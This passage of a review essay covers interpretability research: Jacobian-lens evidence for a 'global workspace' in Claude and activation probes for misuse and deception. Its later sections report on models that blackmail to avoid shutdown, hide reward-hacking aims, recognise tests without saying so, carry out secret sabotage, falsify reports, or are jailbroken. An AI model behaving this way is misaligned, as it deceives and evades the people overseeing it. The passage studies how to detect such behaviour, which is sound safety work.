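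The task also affects what enters the J-space. The researchers gave Claude the same passage with two questions. When they asked for the next word, which had to be an adjective, Claude supplied one, but "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens list. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" or a similar token appeared at three positions in the passage. Claude must have used grammatical information in both cases, but the name of the part of speech entered the J-space only when the question asked for it.

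### Reasoning with an unspoken concept

The strongest results concern concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8", and "spider" appears in the J-lens list at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became "6". They repeated this with 50 questions that each required one unspoken step. After the swap, the predicted new answer ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

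Swaps also affected plans. Claude completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight", and "fight" was in the J-lens list before Claude began that line. After a swap from "fight" to "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning", so Claude must have been using the planned ending to choose the words that led up to it.

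When the researchers swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths, the swap of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" vector happens to contain some of the vector for "6", so that swapping it in inserts the answer directly. In that case, both swaps should work at the same layers.

Opus 4.5 was given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which has the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49. With layers numbered from 0 to 100, 21 reached the top of the J-lens list at around layer 71. The number 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 came first only in the final layers. In activation patching tests, the same depths mattered for the calculation, so the order is less likely to be an artefact of the lens.

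These swaps show that J-lens vectors can redirect the model's reasoning, but another representation of the same concept might do so equally well. To find out, the researchers built concept vectors without using the J-lens. For the report test, they used Claude's activations when someone asked it to talk about a concept. For the reasoning test, they averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues. They then split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each separately:

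| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item among the top five answers | Reasoning: predicted new answer in first place |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the independent vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space values held at normal | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the vectors' variance in the report test and 10–15% in the reasoning test, but it produced most of the effect. The last row shows that the remainder acted mostly by changing the J-space at later layers.

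The report test gave the J-space part an advantage, because the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so equalising the lengths multiplies its strength relative to the remainder by nearly four. But in the injected-thought version, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength, so the rescaling can't explain the whole difference.

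### One representation, many uses

A workspace should make the same information available to many processes. The best example is the swap of "France" for "China", which changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together. The results were less consistent across the full experiment, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each kind of thing. The predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%.

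The swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may handle small integers outside the workspace, or may represent them inside it in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the corresponding words. Only the first explanation would limit what the workspace does, since the second concerns a limitation of the lens. The trials can't establish which is correct, so they support flexible reuse for some concepts but leave it unresolved for the rest.

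### Tasks that ignore the swap

The theory also predicts that routine tasks should carry on without the workspace. The researchers gave Claude eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and swapped the name of the language for another at the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to "French":

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
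| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the answers to the first three kinds of question changed to match the swap on nearly every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. The successful swaps serve as a positive control.

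In this experiment, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens list about equally often during all the tasks, including those that didn't use it. The lens picks out directions that influence the output *on average*, so a word in the list may have no effect on the answer to a particular prompt.

In a similar experiment with eleven passages, Claude had to track the number of characters in a line. When it continued the text, it broke the lines in the right place, and no numbers appeared in the J-lens list. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the same edit changed the answer from "F" to "S". The edit had no effect on where Claude broke lines.

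### Removing the most active vectors

The researchers then suppressed much of the J-space at once by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid simply deleting the answer. Removing vectors from the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but harmed ordinary text prediction much less.

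Across fourteen tasks, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at multiple-choice exams, judging sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, finding the odd one out, and extracting answers from a text. It did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on tasks such as translation, trivia, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped less when it could write out its working, perhaps because the intermediate results were then in the text.

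Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between shallow tasks and tasks that need flexible reasoning. Another possible explanation is that removing J-lens vectors particularly harms the production of new words, since these vectors promote words by definition. In all the tasks where performance held up, the model could choose from a few options or copy words from the prompt, while the tasks where performance fell mostly required it to produce new words. The rule that spares likely next words protects only the next token, not one that the model will need later. Trivia questions, which often need a single step of recall, fit this explanation at least as well as theirs. The experiments with languages and line breaks are better evidence of selectivity, because there Claude produced new text without relying on the swapped information.

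### Which results were built in?

The researchers found these vectors by looking for effects on what the model says, so some of the "discoveries" could simply follow from how they searched:

| Finding | What the search made likely | What could have turned out differently |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Adding a word's vector makes the model more likely to say the word | The remainder of an independent vector could have worked as well |
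| Control on request | Concepts that persist across many tokens show up well | Instructions could have had no effect on which concepts appear |
| Reasoning | Swapping "spider" for "ant" makes "ant" more likely | The answer could have stayed at 8, or changed to "ant" |
| Flexible reuse | The swapped-in country becomes easier to mention | Each question could have depended on a separate representation of the country |
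| Selectivity | Little | The language swap could have changed all the tasks or none |
| Strong effects on later layers | Much of the result | Later components could have treated these vectors like any others |

The last row concerns evidence from the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next layer's MLP responds up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. They present this as a sign of broadcasting, but a search for influential directions will tend to find ones that later layers amplify, because a direction can only affect the final layer through the layers in between.

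Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out exactly what such a search favours. They showed that the strength of any direction v in the averaged Jacobian is a product of three numbers:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer. ρ_τ and ρ_c, which both lie between 0 and 1, measure how consistent that effect is across later token positions and across texts, respectively. If the average effect is 2, ρ_τ is 0.75 and ρ_c is 0.8, the strength is 2 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.2. In the invented "spider" example, the second entry had the larger effect, but the lens could not detect it because the effect reversed between texts, which made ρ_c 0.

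This product doesn't depend on how much of the variation a direction accounts for, so the lens could find directions that vary a great deal or hardly at all. That makes the J-space's share of the variation, which is less than 10%, weak evidence of a bottleneck. The theory also helps explain why a concept that Claude is holding in mind shows up so clearly, since the concept persists from one token to the next. It also implies that the lens can miss information that matters a lot but in a different way in each context.

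Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained to track several hidden variables. They could usually predict how the lens would rank the variables from how long each one persisted, how fast it changed and how much its meaning depended on context. Their mathematics applies to the strongest directions of the averaged Jacobian as a whole, and only indirectly to the vectors for individual words. They take no position on whether those directions form a global workspace.

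None of this explains away the swap from 8 legs to 6. A direction can have a large, consistent effect on the output without representing an unspoken step in a particular piece of reasoning.

### A set, a stream or a workspace?

Anthropic invited three outside assessments and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one of them, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

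1. **A privileged set.** Some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
2. **A privileged stream.** These representations also form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects.
3. **A global workspace.** The stream also connects specialised modules, has a limited capacity, broadcasts its contents to all the modules, and influences what enters next.

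They consider the evidence for the first claim strong. They are less sure of the second, because the representations might have little in common beyond promoting words. Some could be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with fiction, through unrelated mechanisms.

The best evidence of a shared mechanism comes from attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully between token positions. Disabling these heads cut the rate at which Claude reported an injected thought from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower it. Disabling the selected heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, versus 2% for the random heads. Butlin and colleagues call this the right kind of evidence but inconclusive,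 because the scores are averages and the heads might relay only part of the J-space.

The evidence about capacity is also mixed. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, far more than the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. But many of them are aspects of one idea. After Claude had read only "shark", the first word of a list, the J-space contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at once across all the workspace layers, and only one or two in a single layer. This looks more like a bottleneck, although the count leaves out concepts that have no single-token name.

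Much of what the theory requires for the third claim is missing. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of separate, self-contained modules outside the J-space. Without modules, it isn't clear what "global" broadcasting would mean. Many circuits read from the J-space, but nobody has shown that it coordinates specialized modules.

### Ignition and recurrence

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the findings a landmark in another of the commentaries, but their first draft pointed out that the study had not demonstrated ignition. They suggested testing for this by presenting a stimulus at different strengths and checking whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually.

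Gurnee and colleagues then ran a version of this test. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the starting vector for a country with a blend of two countries:

blend = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

The test used blends of two countries, A and B, with 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. As α, the share of A in the blend, rose from 0 to 1, the activation in the early layers moved gradually from B to A. From about layer 38, which is also where the workspace starts according to other measurements, the activation stayed near B and then jumped to A. With the most ambiguous blends, it ended up near A in some sentences and near B in others.

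This resembles ignition, but the sudden switch appeared in the activation as a whole, although the J-space developed it somewhat sooner. Janiak and colleagues, whom the study cites, had already found sharp boundaries of this kind in the middle layers of language models. A network that has to identify which country a sentence is about may well settle on one answer even without a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache accept the result as a sign of an all-or-none transition, but say it remains unclear whether the system's limits resemble those of the human workspace.

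They consider the lack of recurrence a key difference, because the brain's workspace stays active even without outside input, while a transformer computes only in response to input. Two features of transformers may reduce this difference: successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in the arithmetic example, and each word the model writes becomes input for the next pass.

Another experiment prompted by their suggestions is closer to human studies of self-control. The researchers gave Claude a passage that mentioned croissants and the Louvre, implying France without naming it, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked to, but made it name France about five times as often when asked for a different country. The early representation therefore seems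 to help the model suppress an obvious answer. This finding is more specific about function than most of the study's structural evidence.

### Is the claim testable?

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the study relies on an unfalsifiable measure of consciousness. Scientists usually test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions with what people report. But if the theory identifies consciousness with what a system can report, the predictions and the reports come from the same source, so they can never disagree. Hoel thinks the J-lens has this problem because it works backwards from a model's output. He adds that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of output, finds much of the same structure.

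This is a serious objection to using the J-lens to measure phenomenal consciousness. It is less effective against Gurnee and colleagues' claim that the representations behind report also serve other functions. That claim could have been false, and it may be false for number words.

Hoel's criticism of the workspace's boundaries is stronger. The study divides the network into early "sensory" layers, a workspace from about layer 38 to layer 92, and final "motor" layers, where the J-lens list mostly matches the next word. If being reportable were enough to qualify as workspace, the final layers should qualify too. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they drew this boundary somewhat after the fact and have no principled way to define the difference.

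The study shows three distinct blocks of layers in Sonnet 4.5. But according to the study, the change between blocks is more gradual in some models, and sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper. Hoel cites someone else's analysis of open models, in which the three blocks did not appear. He doesn't rely heavily on it because it was not his own and was not an exact replication, but it suggests that the three-part structure may not be a general feature of language models.

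An unnamed AI researcher who commented on Hoel's essay raised a different objection. Any network that has to chain steps efficiently should store intermediate results in a form many components can reuse, so the idea of a workspace adds no predictions. The theory did suggest some useful experiments, including the ones on selectivity and ignition. But if efficient reuse explains the results of those experiments equally well, they can't be evidence for the theory in particular.

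### Finding variables in another model

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He considers the evidence overwhelming that Claude has a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but gives no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace. He also distinguishes interpretability's goal of finding the variables a model computes, such as "spider", from its goal of finding the algorithm that computes and uses them. The J-lens finds variables, and he doesn't expect it to reveal much about the algorithm except by inference.

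With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda tried to replicate the main results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to compute the lens:

| Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Blocks of layers | Present but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
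| Unspoken concepts in another language | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Questions with an unspoken step | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Steps in arithmetic | Failed |

The failures may come from experimental mistakes or Qwen's weaker abilities, so they are not strong evidence against the original findings, but two of the most impressive results from Claude have not yet been replicated in Qwen.

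The result for questions with an unspoken step matters most. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might identify France and then look up its capital. Or it might activate a general idea of Frenchness and the idea of a capital city in parallel, then add them to get "Paris". The second method has no intermediate step, but swapping out "France" would still change the answer because its vector is similar to the one for "Paris". Claude's results count against the second explanation, because swaps of the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer. Qwen's results don't count against it, but Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to require two steps.

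His team also found tokens that may do more than represent variables. When Qwen read an ambiguous sentence, such as the opening of what might be a poem, Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the J-lens list. When the team steered the model away from these tokens and gave it the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," the model missed the pun and listed the health benefits of eggs. The tokens might mark the start of a procedure for working out what kind of text the model is reading. But removing the vectors, rather than steering against them, had little effect, and the team describes the finding as preliminary.

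### Does Claude have conscious access?

If the J-space is a workspace, Claude has at least something like access consciousness. Butlin and colleagues consider the study the most significant evidence of consciousness yet found by examining a language model's internals, but remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness. Global workspace theory was developed to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others, so it may leave out conditions that all people meet and language models don't, such as having a living body. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of phenomenal experience to disappear once scientists understand access in enough detail, but also stress that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

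When Claude described its own stream of consciousness in one experiment, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words at 58% of the positions and layers examined. After the researchers removed the most active J-lens vectors from the early workspace layers, Claude still wrote fluently but in a detached, mechanical way. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Removing the vectors also made Claude's writing detached and mechanical when it described how another person felt on opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, so the change in Claude's self-descriptions is not good evidence that it was reporting experiences of its own.

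### Presence, use or mechanism?

The presence claim is well supported. In Claude's middle layers, the J-lens often reveals concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. It misses others because it has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail", for instance, shows up as "black". It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so it can't distinguish a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog. The researchers can't make sense of some of its lists.

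There is also good evidence that Claude uses many of the unspoken concepts tested. The swaps changed answers as the researchers had predicted, and the effect of the remainder nearly disappeared when they held the J-space at its normal values. To test normal operation, they also removed only the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept, which changed Claude's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's vector for it. But the evidence doesn't cover everything the lens displays, such as the unused "Spanish", or the sizeable minority of reasoning questions on which the swap failed.

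The mechanism claim has only partial support. The researchers know the order in which Claude reaches 21, 42 and 49, and they have found some attention heads that carry J-space content between tokens. They don't know what makes a concept enter the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues list as an open question. They also haven't identified the parts that infer "spider" from "spins webs" or those that turn "spider" into "8". To explain that answer, they would need to find both sets of parts, block the connection between them, and show that "spider" remains readable while the model can no longer give the number of legs.

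## Can a probe be useful without explaining behaviour?

Anthropic's researchers can read "spider" in Claude's activations without knowing how the model gets from "spider" to "8". Some uses of a probe don't require that explanation. A company screening for requests to help with cyberattacks mainly wants to catch them cheaply and with few false alarms. Researchers who take a pragmatic view judge a method by whether it predicts, detects or changes behaviour better than simpler alternatives, even if nobody can explain why it works.

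### The case for pragmatism

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is a prominent statement of this view. In it, the company's interpretability team gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team had found progress disappointing and thought most techniques struggled with the large models, long reasoning and tool use that now matter for safety. It now starts from a "proxy task", a measurable test that tracks progress towards a practical goal, and tries simple methods such as prompting and probing before complicated ones.

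*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They got the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one. They did this with little idea of how the model recognises a test. They still needed some understanding, because, as Google DeepMind's team notes, researchers have to rule out side effects of the steering itself.

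The team's own work on sparse autoencoders pushed it in the same direction. For months it measured them by how accurately they reconstructed activations, but it learned little from the improvements. It learned more by testing the prediction that probes built on sparse-autoencoder features would work better on new kinds of data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false. The team still uses sparse autoencoders to discover things it wasn't looking for, and it does not want all reverse-engineering to stop. Méloux, Portet and colleagues likewise raised the option of settling for explanations that help with prediction and control.

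AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that language models are complex systems like the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracing molecules. A model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The essay also cites a months-long study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers found components involved in one task, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. The essay recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead.

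The argument about size works against explaining a whole model, but a mechanism claim can cover one behaviour on a stated range of prompts. Studying larger patterns doesn't avoid the old problems. In BERT, random directions across many neurons seemed just as meaningful as single neurons. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that asking for results within ten years steers people away from deep science. Darwin, for example, could not have said in advance what a theory of evolution would be good for.

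### Catching cyberattacks

The strongest evidence for the pragmatic view comes from probes used to detect misuse. Using a second language model to check every conversation for harmful content may double the cost of running the service. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations the first model has already computed.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same model prompted to act as a classifier:

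| Error on test data | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
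| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted total | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

In the total, a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe's error was close to the classifier's, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the researchers used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini, the error was lower than with either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

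The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt. If each of those 100 tokens scores 10 and every other token scores −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe instead uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, which here would be 10. The researchers solved the problem without learning anything about how Gemini represents an attack.

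More recent probes have outperformed some text monitors. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small recurrent network on the activations of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3 reading the text. In a replay of recorded attacks, it would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, if an alert by the end of the response counts as blocking the attack. The probe was trained on more than a million passages that an AI judge had labelled under the same policy as the test passages. That may explain part of its lead, but a company that deploys a probe can train it the same way.

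### Catching lies

Deception is harder to detect from text, because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and the truth from another. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though one of them did have it. A probe trained on a wide range of other falsehoods distinguished the two denials with an AUROC of 0.995, although the transcripts looked the same. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in the same setting.

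They also tested probes on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and the best text monitor, which could not see the agent's private reasoning, had 0.977. The probe used far less compute. But an agent that had developed its own reasons for sabotage, rather than following instructions, might have different activations.

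A probe with an excellent AUROC can still be a poor detector. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Suppose for simplicity that these rates apply to whole conversations, and that 100 conversations in 100,000 are deceptive. At the 2% threshold, the probe would flag about 57 deceptive conversations and 1,998 honest ones, so only about one alert in 36 would be correct. That may be good enough to choose conversations for a closer look, but not to block them automatically.

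This probe also shows that detecting deception doesn't require explaining it. The deceptive runs came from Gemini, but the researchers replayed them through another model, GLM 4.7 Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe therefore used GLM's representation of the resulting text, not the process that led Gemini to deceive, and it still detected many of the cases.

A single probe may not suit every type of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved the AUC by 0.032 with one universal probe and by 0.108 when they matched a probe to each type. They got the larger gain by choosing the best probes after seeing the results, so it is closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect.

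### Auditing with the J-lens

Developers have to know what they are looking for to train a monitor, but an auditor investigating strange behaviour often doesn't know what to look for. The J-lens may help because it lists words that an activation tends to make the model output, without anyone choosing the words in advance.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.5 could search for anything it liked. It looked up interpretability research, and the auditing agent returned invented results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and reported progress it had made up. At a token inside the false results, the J-lens list included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". This suggests that Claude took the results for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model), but it doesn't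 show that the suspicion caused Claude to leave them out.

In another case, researchers trained a model to exploit supposed biases in its reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model added chocolate to recipes, for example, and concealed its aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 J-lens words as it began to answer, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a version without the hidden aim, and neither word appeared with the logit lens. But the researchers already knew which two words to count. An auditor would have had to notice them among words such as "chat" and "assistant".

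In his commentary on the study, Nanda calls both cases very impressive. He says he would not have thought of a prompt injection, and that finding the hidden aim originally took many researchers a while. He warns that training a model to have a narrow aim can make it represent that aim constantly, so the signal may be weaker in ordinary models. He expects the J-lens to be more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them, because it will miss important things and produce many false positives.

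Reading a 1,000-token transcript at 25 layers produces 25,000 lists, enough to make false positives likely. If "fraud" appeared for no good reason in one list in 10,000, an auditor would expect to see it two or three times. These false positives are a serious problem if the auditor treats the word as a finding, but they do little harm if the auditor tests it first, for instance by making the false search results look more trustworthy and checking whether Claude then reports them.

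Interventions with the J-lens can also be ambiguous. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. The researchers concluded that recognising the test had helped keep the model from attempting blackmail. Nanda points out that removing these vectors may just make the words harder to write. The model reads its own reasoning as it writes, so losing the remark "this is a test" could change its decision even if its unspoken awareness had no effect.

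Anthropic also gave the J-lens to an automated auditor, which judged 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The auditor did moderately better with the J-lens than with sparse autoencoders. In four transcripts it did about as well as with natural-language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description. In the other two it did much worse, scoring 4.5 out of 10 against 10.0 in one and 6.0 against 9.9 in the other. The comparison favoured natural-language autoencoders because the correct answers came from an earlier study that used them. No auditor worked without one of these tools, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the J-lens adds to reading the transcript.

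### A test with a known answer

Auditors especially want to detect models that recognise a test but don't say so. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 27B to add § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model began to reason. They built every method on the original model, so no method relied on the meaning of §.

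| Method | Median AUC on four datasets | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten linear probes | 0.661 | 0.512–0.850 |
| Best of 22 J-lens measures | 0.717 | 0.516–0.821 |
| J-lens measure based on Anthropic's | 0.531 | 0.446–0.676 |
| Best activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.632 | 0.517–0.716 |

Even these figures overstate how well the methods work, because three of the rows show the best of many attempts. On one dataset, the first word of the prompt predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, better than any method in the table. The methods therefore failed the pragmatists' own standard on that dataset.

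The result counts less against the J-lens in cases like the blackmail test. The model tended to add § where the original model had remarked that a prompt looked like an exam question, but not where it had remarked that someone might be testing its behaviour. A method for detecting suspicion could therefore miss the symbol, which tracked something else. One direction was useful for steering despite a median AUC of only 0.485. Adding it at six layers raised the rate of § on one set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%.

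### Can anyone predict when a detector will fail?

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. By the same reasoning, a probe whose mechanism is unknown might stop working on new inputs or after further training, and nobody could predict when.

A probe's accuracy can depend on how both the model and the probe were trained. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers gave four models further reinforcement learning that did not target the probe. On data outside the probe's training domain, the average AUC fell to 0.376, worse than guessing, with large differences between models. In the paper's own experiments, truth probes trained only on contexts where the model had not deceived anyone scored near zero at the final layer, while probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000.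 This is probably because an honest model's answer always matches the truth, so a probe trained only on honest answers can learn to detect the answer rather than the truth.

But a researcher could have predicted this failure without knowing the model's mechanism, by asking what else the labels might track. The same is true of the probe that averaged over 900,000 tokens. In both cases, the researcher would only have needed to know what the probe responds to, which is much easier to find out than how the model works.

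The objection also applies to the alternatives. Nobody can explain how a language model that monitors another one works either. As a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the attacks in very long prompts, while the selected probe missed 3%. These studies also haven't shown that a monitor based on a known mechanism would be more reliable. The disappointing results of sparse-autoencoder probes are only indirect evidence on this, because a sparse autoencoder provides a list of features rather than a mechanism.

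The objection is strongest where developers lack realistic examples. They can generate as many example cyberattacks as they like and retest a probe after every round of training, but their examples of deception come from models that they instructed or trained to deceive. A probe can do well on all of these examples and still have an unknown error rate on the case that worries developers most, a model that has come to hide its aims on its own.
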